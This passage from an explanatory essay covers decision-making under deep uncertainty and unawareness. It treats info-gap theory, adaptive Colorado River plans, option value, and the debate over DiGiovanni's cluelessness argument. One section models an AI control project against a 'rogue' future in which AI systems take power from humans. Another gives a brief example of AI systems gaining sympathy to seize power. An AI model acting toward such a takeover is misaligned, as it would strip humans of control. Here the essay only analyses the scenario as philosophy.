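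More runs would not reveal a factor missing from the model, just as dividing refrigerator leaks more finely would not have revealed the damage to the ozone layer. Robust decision making helps somewhat before the runs begin, because people with different interests may suggest different factors. RAND's analysts also borrow from an older method, assumption-based planning, in which planners search a written plan for assumptions that, if wrong, would make it fail. This can uncover assumptions that people had made without noticing, but only if somebody thinks of them.

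A robust option can also protect against unlisted causes by leaving a reserve. Extra water in Lake Powell helps equally whether the river dries up or deliveries fall short for a reason nobody put in the model.

### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory starts from a best guess and measures how wrong it can be before an option stops meeting a requirement. Let g be the best guess, U(h) the set of all values within a distance h of g, and R(a, u) the result of option a if the true value is u. If the chooser requires a result of at least r, the robustness of a is:

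robustness(a) = the largest h for which R(a, u) is at least r for every u in U(h)

The Colorado thresholds can illustrate the formula, although the bureau did not use it. The best guess here is the river's average flow from 2000 to 2024, which was 12.4 maf a year. If the thresholds are treated as exact, maximum flexibility tolerates an error of up to 4.3 maf in that guess, the preferred option 2.3 maf and basic coordination 0.5 maf. The supply-driven option has no robustness, because it fails even if the guess is right.

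Moshe Sniedovich, a specialist in operations research, objects that this is maximin applied to the neighbourhood of a guess. For each h, the analyst checks the worst case within distance h of the guess. Under deep uncertainty the guess may be far from the truth, in which case an option's performance near the guess is little evidence of how it will actually perform. Suppose option A works for average flows between 8 and 13 maf, and option B for flows between 11 and 18. If the guess is 12.4, A tolerates an error of 0.6 and B an error of 1.4, so B is more robust. If the guess is 11.5, A tolerates 1.5 and B only 0.5, so A is more robust.

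Ben-Haim replies that maximin requires a worst case fixed in advance, whereas info-gap theory sets no limit on the error and shows how much error each option can bear. He also recommends plotting robustness against the requirement, so that people can see how much robustness they lose by demanding more. His reply shows that the method can work without a known worst case, but its results still depend on the guess. An analyst could repeat the calculation from several guesses, which would bring her close to robust decision making. But as with penalties for model misspecification, she could vary only what the model already contains, and increasing h would not add a factor the model leaves out.

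### Parallel small worlds

The statistician Simon French wants to keep probabilities where people have grounds for them. French (2017), in *Cynefin*, considers uncertainties so deep that the plausible probabilities run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so an ordinary analysis does little to settle the decision. One response is to build several small worlds, each a scenario that fixes the deep uncertainties in a different way. The analyst calculates expected utilities within each scenario but assigns no probabilities to the scenarios.

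Suppose a city must choose between a reservoir and a desalination plant. It has no idea whether the climate will become drier, but it has good estimates of building costs and demand. The utility values are illustrative.

| | Climate becomes drier | Climate stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 2 | 9 |
| Desalination plant | 5 | 7 |

The table shows that the council's choice depends on the climate and not on, say, the price of concrete. It does not show what to build. Averaging each row would favour the plant, but that is Laplace's rule again, and the average would favour the reservoir if "climate stays the same" were split into two scenarios with the same scores. French warns that it is not straightforward to justify analyses in parallel small worlds or to interpret their results. For example, comparing a 5 in one world with a 7 in another assumes that utilities have the same scale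 in both.

French also explains why further calculation cannot supply missing factors. Nearly all the tools of statistics and risk analysis require people to understand the relevant causes and effects well enough to build a model. Until they do, they need methods for working out what to model, such as exploratory data analysis and structured group discussion. These methods can help people identify new factors, but can't show that they have found them all.

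### Plans that change with the evidence

An adaptive plan specifies what people will do now, what they will monitor and how they will respond. A signpost is something they monitor, such as the level of a lake, and a trigger is the signpost value at which they act. A pathway is a sequence of actions with points where people can switch to another sequence.

An earlier study of the Colorado, which the bureau and the seven river states finished in 2012, tested such plans in 23,508 futures. The signposts were the levels of Lake Powell and Lake Mead and the river's flow over the previous five years. Whenever one fell below its trigger, the simulated managers carried out the next project on a list that included water recycling and desalination. In a 2015 follow-up, Bloom described a pathway on which managers would find 2.1 maf a year of new supplies or savings by 2030. If the river then seemed to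 be in severe decline, they would raise this to more than 3.6 maf a year in the following decade. Triggers that led to earlier action reduced the number of futures in which the lakes fell too low, but widened the range of possible costs.

The government's 2026 plan is also adaptive, partly because the seven states could not agree on a longer one. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026), a framework of principles and limits will last until 2036, but officials expect to renew the detailed rules every two years. Officials will consult on further measures if they expect Lake Powell to fall below 3,500 feet, and they may add other critical levels that nobody has yet identified. Frequent renewal makes it easier to respond to discoveries, but farms and cities know less about how much water they will get in later years. The plan starts with little stored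 water, since both lakes reached a record low in August 2026.

A signpost gives more protection if it measures the harm rather than one of its causes. A trigger based on a lake's level would respond to anything that drains the lake, including causes missing from every model, while one based on snowfall would respond only to a lack of snow. But the lake's level wouldn't reveal a different kind of harm, such as poison in the water, so even a well-designed signpost helps mainly with unlisted causes of listed harms.

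### What flexibility is worth

Option value is the value of being able to change course later, and a person can estimate it without naming what she might discover. The conservationist from the earlier example could release the cactus-eating moth everywhere now, or try it for five years on a remote island, where she could still wipe it out. Let q be the chance that the moth does some serious harm she has not thought of, and suppose for now that a trial would always reveal that harm. The utilities are illustrative.

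| | No unlisted harm | Unlisted harm | Expected value if q = 0.05 | Expected value if q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everywhere now | 10 | −20 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Island trial first | 8 | −2 | 7.5 | 6 |

If there is no harm, the trial yields 2 units less than immediate release, because the cactus spreads on the mainland while she waits. If there is harm, it yields 18 more. The expected values are 10 − 30q for immediate release and 8 − 10q for the trial, so the trial is better if q is above 0.1. To choose between them, she needs only q and a rough idea of how bad the harm would be. If her model gives no probability to an unlisted harm, q is zero and the trial looks 2 units worse than immediate release.

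The calculation changes if the trial can miss the harm. Suppose it reveals the harm only half the time, and that she otherwise releases the moth everywhere, for a total of −22. With q = 0.2, the trial is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−12) = 4, the same as immediate release. Flexibility therefore has value only if the discovery comes while she can still act on it. A five-year trial of R-12 would not have met this condition, because the ozone warning came 43 years after commercial production began. By then, stopping production could not remove the gas already in the air.

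### Precaution from past surprises

The conservationist still needs a reason for her value of q. In 2013 Grant and Quiggin argued that experience can provide one. Someone who has repeatedly discovered possibilities she had overlooked has inductive grounds for thinking there are more, even though she cannot describe them. If surprises in a field have mostly been bad, she also has grounds for expecting the next one to be bad. They therefore treat the precautionary principle as a heuristic, a rule of thumb that limits her choices because she knows her model is incomplete. Under this rule, she should avoid acts prone to unfavourable surprises, even if they look best on her list.

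Suppose she finds records of 20 earlier releases of foreign species for pest control, 5 of which did serious harm that nobody had listed beforehand. That suggests a q of about 0.25, well above the 0.1 at which the trial becomes worthwhile. For actual releases in Australia, Steele and Stefánsson report that the moth released in the 1920s eradicated the cactus, but that some other prominent releases ended less well.

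She can use this heuristic without naming the missing factor, but she has to choose which past cases count as similar. If she counts all methods of pest control instead of only those that use foreign species, the proportion of bad surprises may be much lower. The argument is also weaker in fields where surprises are often good, as they sometimes are in drug research.

Precaution has a downside when the familiar option is dangerous. Someone who applied the heuristic in 1930 might have rejected R-12 as a new compound with unknown effects. Rejecting it would have avoided damage to the ozone layer, but families would have kept using refrigerators that could poison them.

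## Whether coarse knowledge leaves options incomparable

The main harms at stake in the choice between ammonia and R-12 fell on people living within a century or two of it. Impartial altruists want to judge an act by all its consequences for everyone, however distant in space or time. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people understand these consequences too coarsely to have grounds, by this standard, for ranking any act above another or for calling any two equally good. He writes mainly for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them give priority to the very long run.

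### The three premises

*Cluelessness*, a summary DiGiovanni (2026) posted in June, breaks the argument into three premises. In his terms, a person "c-prefers" act A to act B if she prefers A because of an impartial comparison of everything the two acts might lead to.

- The normative premise is that she needs an argument that A has the higher "expected value" in a broad sense. She must in some sense expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would rate A higher. A rule of thumb that favours A is not enough.
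- The conceptual premise is that if her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no argument for expecting her idealised self to rate A higher than B, lower, or the same. She should then not give the acts precise expected values, and should not always force herself to make a best guess.
- The empirical premise is that, because of unawareness, people's understanding of any two acts is that coarse.

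It follows that nobody is justified in c-preferring any act to any other. A person can still have other reasons to act, such as compassion or a rule against dishonesty, so DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters. In August 2026 he added that people probably cannot currently compare any two acts impartially, but might be able to compare some with far better evidence and concepts.

One natural response is to ignore the argument. If it is right, a person has no good reason to choose one act over another, so she loses nothing by assuming it is wrong. *A case for ignoring unawareness* (Crisford, 2026) sets out this response and DiGiovanni's answer, which is that she does lose something if compassion and honesty also give her reasons to act. If impartial altruism gives her none, she should be acting on those other reasons.

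The empirical premise rests on two gaps in people's knowledge. People are only coarsely aware of many futures they have thought of, and the futures they have not thought of at all fall into the catch-all. Both gaps differ from what the philosopher Hilary Greaves called complex cluelessness in 2016. A person faces complex cluelessness if she has some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act tend to be better, some reasons to think the same of the other act, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

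Unawareness can produce complex cluelessness, but either can occur without the other. Curing children of malaria may speed up or slow down population growth, and growth may help or harm later generations. A donor who has considered all these effects and still cannot weigh the reasons is clueless in Greaves's sense without having overlooked anything. Conversely, someone who takes an umbrella on a walk is unaware of many possible outcomes, but has no reason to think that those outcomes favour leaving the umbrella at home.

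### A set of expected values for each act

In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) proposes "unawareness-inclusive expected value" to make the argument precise. The altruist lists the hypotheses she is aware of, such as "AI systems with harmful goals take over", and adds a catch-all. For each hypothesis, she imagines some finer versions as rough stand-ins for fully detailed futures and gives each a value. She represents her beliefs by a representor, a set of probability distributions over all the finer versions. These distributions may depend on the act she chooses. She then calculates the act's expected value under every distribution in the set.

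DiGiovanni imagines two finer versions of the AI hypothesis. In the first, the AI systems turn everything within reach into paperclips, and in the second, they leave 1 per cent of it to humans. One distribution gives these versions weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If, for illustration, the versions are worth 0 and 1, the hypothesis is worth 0.2 under the first distribution and 0.8 under the second. Other models of coarse awareness also produce ranges, but most then reduce the range to a single score. DiGiovanni refuses to do this because averaging 0.2 and 0.8 would require weighting the two distributions, and the altruist has no grounds for any particular weights.

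He compares acts by a version of maximality, under which one act is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the representor. If neither act is better and their expected values differ under at least one distribution, the acts are incomparable.

| | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Act A | 1 | 1 |
| Act B | −5 | 10 |
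| Act C | −6 | 9 |

Act B is better than act C because it is ahead by 1 under each distribution, even though their ranges overlap. Wide ranges alone therefore do not make acts incomparable. Act A is better than doing nothing, but B is incomparable with both A and doing nothing. DiGiovanni points out an odd result of this kind. Only A is certain to be better than doing nothing, yet the altruist has no reason to choose it over B.

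The value of A also depends on what other people would have done. Suppose that if the altruist does A, somebody else will give up a plan to do B. Her act then replaces −5 with 1 under the first distribution, a gain of 6, and replaces 10 with 1 under the second, a loss of 9, so doing A is no longer better than doing nothing.

### An AI safety project in numbers

DiGiovanni applies the model to work on AI control, which aims to keep powerful AI systems from doing damage even if their goals are harmful. He assumes that civilisation will soon settle permanently into one of four futures. In the "rogue" future, AI systems that have taken power from humans go on to colonise space. In the "benevolent" and "malevolent" futures, humans with relatively good or bad values do so. "Other" is the catch-all. The project changes the probabilities of these futures but not their values, so its effect is:

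change in total value = the sum, over the four futures, of change in probability × value

In the first case he considers, the project lowers the probability of the rogue future by 0.02 and raises those of the benevolent, malevolent and other futures by 0.01, 0.001 and 0.009. Their values are 0.7, 2.0, −0.2 and 0:

−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2.0 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

If the benevolent future is worth 0.2 instead of 2.0 and nothing else changes, the project does harm:

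−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = −0.0122

The table gives all six of his cases, in three pairs. Each cell lists the futures in the order rogue, benevolent, malevolent, other.

| Case | Changes in probability, in percentage points | Values of the futures | Change in total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2, +1, +0.1, +0.9 | 0.7, 2.0, −0.2, 0 | +0.0058 |
| 2 | −2, +1, +0.1, +0.9 | 0.7, 0.2, −0.2, 0 | −0.0122 |
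| 3 | −0.5, +1, +0.5, −1 | 0, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| 4 | +0.5, +1, +0.5, −2 | 0, 0.6, −0.1, 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| 5 | −0.2, +0.2, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.6, −0.5, −0.2 | +0.0010 |
| 6 | −0.2, +0.04, 0, +0.16 | 0.1, 0.6, −0.5, −0.2 | −0.0003 |

DiGiovanni writes that his point is that the numbers are "pulled out of thin air". He thinks nobody has grounds for ranges narrow enough to determine the sign.

The first pair depends on how coarsely outcomes are described. "Benevolent humans colonise space" covers futures that differ greatly in value, and he lets its value run from 0.2 to 2. He presents the pair as a question of whether the benevolent future is better than the rogue one. But with the other figures fixed, the project helps only if the benevolent future is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as the rogue future. This is because half of the probability taken from the rogue future goes to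 outcomes other than the benevolent one, mostly to the catch-all, which is worth nothing in this pair.

In the other two pairs, the sign changes because probability moves into or out of the catch-all. In case 4, the project backfires, perhaps because AI companies grow complacent, and probability moves from "other" futures worth 0.5 to the rogue future. In case 6, most of the probability taken from the rogue future goes to "other" futures worth −0.2, such as the aftermath of a war.

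The cases show that the sign can change, but the project is incomparable with inaction only if a reasonable representor contains cases of both signs. DiGiovanni lets the value of each future vary independently, which he calls a simplification, but whatever would make a benevolent future disappointing might make a rogue one disappointing too. Suppose the benevolent future is always worth three times the rogue one, and the other figures are those of case 1. The project then does good whenever the rogue future is worth more than 0.02, and case 2 is impossible. An altruist who could defend such a link could answer the first pair of cases, but not the other pairs.

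### Can a coarse outcome have a value?

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, who defend giving priority to the long run, think that ordinary expected value can handle unawareness. They argue that people lack information under both uncertainty and unawareness, but can still make trade-offs between possibilities. They also doubt that reasonable beliefs about AI risk are very imprecise. They think no reasonable representor contains a distribution on which spending $100 on reducing the risk saves as few as 0.001 lives in expectation.

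DiGiovanni answers that someone who is merely uncertain can say exactly which outcomes she is trading off. He argues that impartial values apply to fully detailed futures, which an unaware person cannot describe, so precise expected values are not well defined for her. But Jeffrey's weighted average gives even a broad description a value. She lacks only a reason to choose one set of weights over another. DiGiovanni's second reply fits this problem better. It is that even if she could define a precise value, for example by giving the catch-all a utility as Karni and Vierø do, any particular number would be arbitrary. As for the 0.001 lives, he thinks Greaves and MacAskill underestimate how easily such efforts could make things worse.

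Richard Ngo, another critic, objects that the argument would undermine everyday choices too. People choose careers and spouses without a precise model of the outcomes and without being aware of every possibility, yet they are presumably not clueless about all of these choices. DiGiovanni replies that a model is too coarse when the comparison between options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the model's details. In everyday matters, people often understand what produces the results and have a long record of success. They have neither when they try to improve the whole future, and they have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good act look bad.

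Applying this test still takes judgment. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that it is unclear at what point understanding becomes too coarse to trust a best guess. Buhler also rejects the most radical reading of the argument, on which people are clueless in every decision.

A further objection is that best guesses only have to beat chance. Gregory Lewis points out that forecasters do better than chance on hard questions about world politics, and thinks this is a reason to place some trust in guesses about which acts are better. DiGiovanni counts this as weak evidence for such guesses. But he also points to the lack of any direct test of guesses about total consequences, the biases in which hypotheses occur to people, and explicit models like the one above, and says it is unclear how to weigh all this up. Guesses that are right more often than not can also do harm on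 average. If a guess has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and a success gains 1 while a mistake loses 2, acting on it loses 0.2 on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2).

### Do the unknown consequences cancel out?

MacAskill has also said that the chance of unexpected good cancels out the harm an act might do through remote, unforeseeable effects, such as changing who will be born. The altruist can then go back to the effects she can estimate. This objection applies the principle of indifference to the catch-all, a category whose contents nobody can list.

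DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether the unknown consequences are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance. Suppose someone campaigns for the welfare of digital minds (AI systems that may have feelings) and treats the unknown effects as balanced. She then discovers that her campaign could help dangerous AI systems win public sympathy and take power. This is bad news in itself, and it may also be evidence about what else she has missed. To update correctly, she would need to know how likely she was to think of this possibility, given various things the catch-all might contain. DiGiovanni thinks nobody can estimate that precisely enough to guide a choice.

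The known possibilities may also be a biased sample. People who like to act may think mainly of reasons an intervention would work, and cautious people of reasons it would fail. Personal interests and chance conversations also affect which possibilities people think of. DiGiovanni claims that nobody can justify setting the bias at exactly zero, but does not claim that it runs in a particular direction.

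Robi Rahman, a reader of the June summary, argued that if a discovery breaks the symmetry, it carries information about the unknown effects, so the altruist should update her estimate and act on it. DiGiovanni answered that such discoveries point in several directions, and that an ambiguous update is different from no update.

Balance and incomparability have different practical results. If unknown effects cancel exactly, a foreseeable benefit of 1 settles the altruist's choice. If they may add anything from −100 to 100, the total runs from −99 to 101, and under maximality the benefit does not settle her choice. DiGiovanni's reply shows that exact balance needs an argument, but not how wide the range should be. That width determines whether the benefit settles the choice, as it would if the unknown effects were between −0.5 and 0.5.

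### Objections that would remain if the list were complete

Several critics object to incomparability itself, so their objections would apply even to someone who knew every possible outcome in full detail but had imprecise probabilities. The simplest objection is that people always have to choose something. DiGiovanni agrees, but being forced to choose does not give them an impartial reason to prefer either option.

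Other critics think that people make better decisions in practice if they use precise probabilities. DiGiovanni asks how they measure "better". If they mean more value on average over a collection of decisions, they have already assumed a precise distribution over decisions. This reply is weaker where people can check their predictions against outcomes. A forecaster can count her past errors without settling which decisions she will face next, but nobody can count errors in predicting effects on the distant future.

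Gustafsson argues that someone with incomparable options is open to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves her worse off. Suppose she finds B incomparable with both A and a slightly better version, A+. She may swap A+ for B, since neither is better, and then swap B for A, ending up with A when she could have kept A+. DiGiovanni replies that the argument relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen and not on earlier choices. He finds this principle much less plausible than his normative premise. Someone who remembers giving up A+ could refuse the second swap. He adds that she cannot use the threat of a money pump to work out which act has the better consequences.

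In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni defends indeterminate beliefs separately from unawareness and says that accepting them does not by itself imply large changes in priorities. He needs the empirical premise to argue for such changes.

### Thornley on third options and coin tosses

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, where DiGiovanni publishes, ran a competition for critiques of his argument. It drew 76 entries, according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). It also offered a prize of up to $50,000 for an exceptional entry, which according to *Announcing* could be either a solution as promising as existing ones or a decisive objection. The judges, Andreas Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, withheld this prize because no essay had significantly changed their minds, but it remains open. Since DiGiovanni was judging critiques of his own argument, the decision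 is not an independent test of it.

In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley (2026) imagines someone who knows so little about a claim X that her representor includes probabilities for X below 0.01 and above 0.99. She can choose an action that saves 100 lives if X is true, another that saves 100 lives if X is false, or a third that saves one life for certain. The table shows the expected number of lives saved for three of her probabilities.

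| Option | P(X) = 0.005 | P(X) = 0.5 | P(X) = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 if X is true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Save 100 if X is false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin to choose between the first two | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without the coin, maximality permits her to save one life for certain, because each bet does worse than that under some distribution. But under every distribution, at least one of the bets saves at least 50 lives in expectation. Thornley thinks it would plainly be wrong to choose the certain option, and that she must therefore be justified in preferring at least one of the bets to it. If so, the normative premise is false.

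The coin toss is a problem even for someone who accepts all three premises. It saves 50 lives in expectation under every distribution, so by maximality it is better than saving one life for certain. Thornley calls an act nowhere-optimal if it is not best under any distribution in the representor. If there are finitely many acts, and the representor includes its boundary and every weighted average of its members, then for each nowhere-optimal act some random mixture of acts has higher expected value under every distribution. Thornley therefore proposes never choosing a nowhere-optimal act, and permits any act that is uniquely best under some distribution. A person can find a permitted act by maximising expected value with the probabilities she would give if forced to name numbers, which is close to ordinary practice.

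The bets alone do not refute DiGiovanni, whose conclusion is about real acts with coarsely known consequences. Thornley's example of a real act is a $5 gift to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, a charity for seriously ill children. We could hardly find on reflection that giving $5 is better than both giving $4.99 and giving $5.01, so Thornley argued that the gift is nowhere-optimal.

A commenter found a flaw in this test, and Thornley accepted the point. The three gifts might tie for best, and a mixture need not beat an act that ties. In the lives example, saving 49 for certain is always worse than tossing the coin, but saving 50 for certain ties with it. Thornley now suggests asking whether the act could ever rank at least joint best after reflection. He thinks his $5 gift could not, but concedes that this test is much harder to run. He also said that "almost back" to ordinary practice may have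 been an overstatement.

Clifton would not let an act override common-sense morality just because it is best under one distribution, since it may be terrible under another. He also doubts that people can tell which real acts are nowhere-optimal, given how many options they have. And he dislikes preferring a coin toss between two acts to a third act when neither is better than the third, because the preference disappears once the coin has landed.

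Thornley admits that the last implication can become even stranger. Suppose each of the two bets saves 1,000 lives if it wins, and the probability of X may be as low as 0.0005 or as high as 0.9995. A lottery that gives a 1 per cent chance of each bet and a 98 per cent chance of saving nobody has an expected value of 10 lives under every distribution. It therefore beats saving one life for certain, though neither bet does so on its own. Thornley replies that anyone who rejects such results must also reject a principle that seems hard to deny, such as the principle that an act is better if its expected value is higher under every distribution.

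### Vinding on degrees of justification

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) criticizes maximality for being all or nothing. Suppose a group of people face torture for life, and one act might prevent all of it or might, at worst, add a nanosecond. Under maximality, this act is incomparable with doing nothing. If a tiny piece of evidence then rules out the extra nanosecond, the act becomes strictly better, although the case for it has hardly changed.

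Vinding proposes letting justification come in degrees. For an act whose expected value, compared with doing nothing, runs from a low figure L below zero to a high figure H above it, one simple measure is:

degree = (H + L) / (H − L)

The degree runs from −1 to 1. An act with a certain benefit of 1 and long-run effects between −10 and 10 has a range of −9 to 11 and a degree of 0.1. If the long-run effects may be ten times as large, the degree falls to 0.01 but stays above zero. To compare two acts, Vinding divides the difference between the midpoints of their ranges by the sum of their half-widths, unless one act is better under every distribution, in which case it is favoured fully. If neither is, an act worth between −1 and 100 is favoured over one worth between −100 and 1 to a degree of 0.98.

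The measure is calculated from the endpoints of a range, and for very coarse outcomes these are guesses too. In DiGiovanni's first pair of cases, the AI project's value runs from −0.0122 to +0.0058, giving a degree of −0.36. If the benevolent future could be worth 3 instead of 2, the range would extend to +0.0158 and the degree would be +0.13. DiGiovanni made this kind of objection in reply to the essay. He sees no reason to think the upper endpoint is larger or smaller in magnitude than the lower one, so the degrees may be as vague as the comparison they replace. Vinding answers that the vague zone would be much narrower than under maximality. He thinks research and flexible resources have enough in their favour to fall outside it, while DiGiovanni thinks their side effects could easily dominate.

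Clifton objected that the comparison can reverse when the same background is added to both acts. Vinding gave an example with four distributions, in which the background is worth −1, −1, 1 and 1.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Act B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Act A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Act B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

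The measure favours A without the background and B with it, though the background doesn't change the difference between the acts in any column. Vinding thinks this may be acceptable, because the measure compares expected totals, which the background affects. But it is a serious problem for an impartial altruist, because most of the universe is background that neither act affects and that she knows little about. Clifton suggested comparing the acts under each distribution first and then taking the midpoint of the differences. In this example the differences run from −1 to 1, so the rule would favour neither act, but Clifton noted that it can rank three acts in a circle.

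Vinding mainly argues that some graded rule is better than maximality, and he does not insist on midpoints. Mogensen found the objections to maximality important but was unsure how to understand the alternative, since whether to prefer A to B seems to be a yes-or-no question.

### Comparing reasons without adding everything up

Other critics reject the demand to compare total consequences. Some philosophers recommend simple heuristics for the long run, and others hold that some acts are obviously better than others, so any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni answers that we need a reason to think a heuristic tracks total consequences. He also doubts that anyone can directly perceive which act has the better total when the total includes so many consequences.

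*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé, 2025) develops a more systematic proposal called bracketing, in which a person sets aside the consequences she is clueless about and decides based on the rest. In the bottom-up version, she sets aside everyone for whom it is unclear which act is better and adds up the effects on the others. In the top-down version, she looks for the largest groups of people for whom the combined comparison is clear and follows that comparison.

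The two can differ, as in the following example. A donor chooses between charities A and B, and her probability for some claim X ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows how much better off each of three people would be if she chose A.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is true | −1 | +10 | −5 | +4 |
| X is false | −1 | −5 | +10 | +4 |

It is unclear whether A is better than B for Ben, and the same is true for Cara. Bottom-up bracketing sets Ben and Cara aside and recommends B, for Ann's sake. But the total is higher with A whether X is true or false, so top-down bracketing recommends A. The bottom-up version therefore violates statewise dominance, the principle that an act with a better outcome in every state is better. Both versions can also rank acts in a circle. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural extension of bracketing to sequences of choices avoids the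 losing trades that such circles might allow.

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), the other second-place essay, published under the pseudonym Impartial Partially, defends the bottom-up version. As DiGiovanni summarises the case, altruistic reasons come from individual people. Ann has a complaint against A, neither Ben nor Cara has a clear complaint against B, and a total cannot have a complaint because it is not a person.

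DiGiovanni said the essay had moved him towards the bottom-up version, but he doubts that it will guide real choices. A gift to a malaria charity seems good for some people in the distant future and bad for others, and bracketing does not remove those people if the effect on each is clear. The donor still has to balance their gains and losses, which she could not do before. Mogensen raised the problem of identifying people across different futures. If the donor invents a name for whoever would be well off under B, that "person" may be certain to lose from A.

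DiGiovanni also suggested that the basic unit might be a person at a moment rather than a whole life. The choice of unit can change what bracketing recommends. If the donor in the example treats Ann and Ben as one household, the household gains 9 or loses 6 from choosing A, depending on X. Nobody then has a clear interest in either charity, so bottom-up bracketing recommends nothing.
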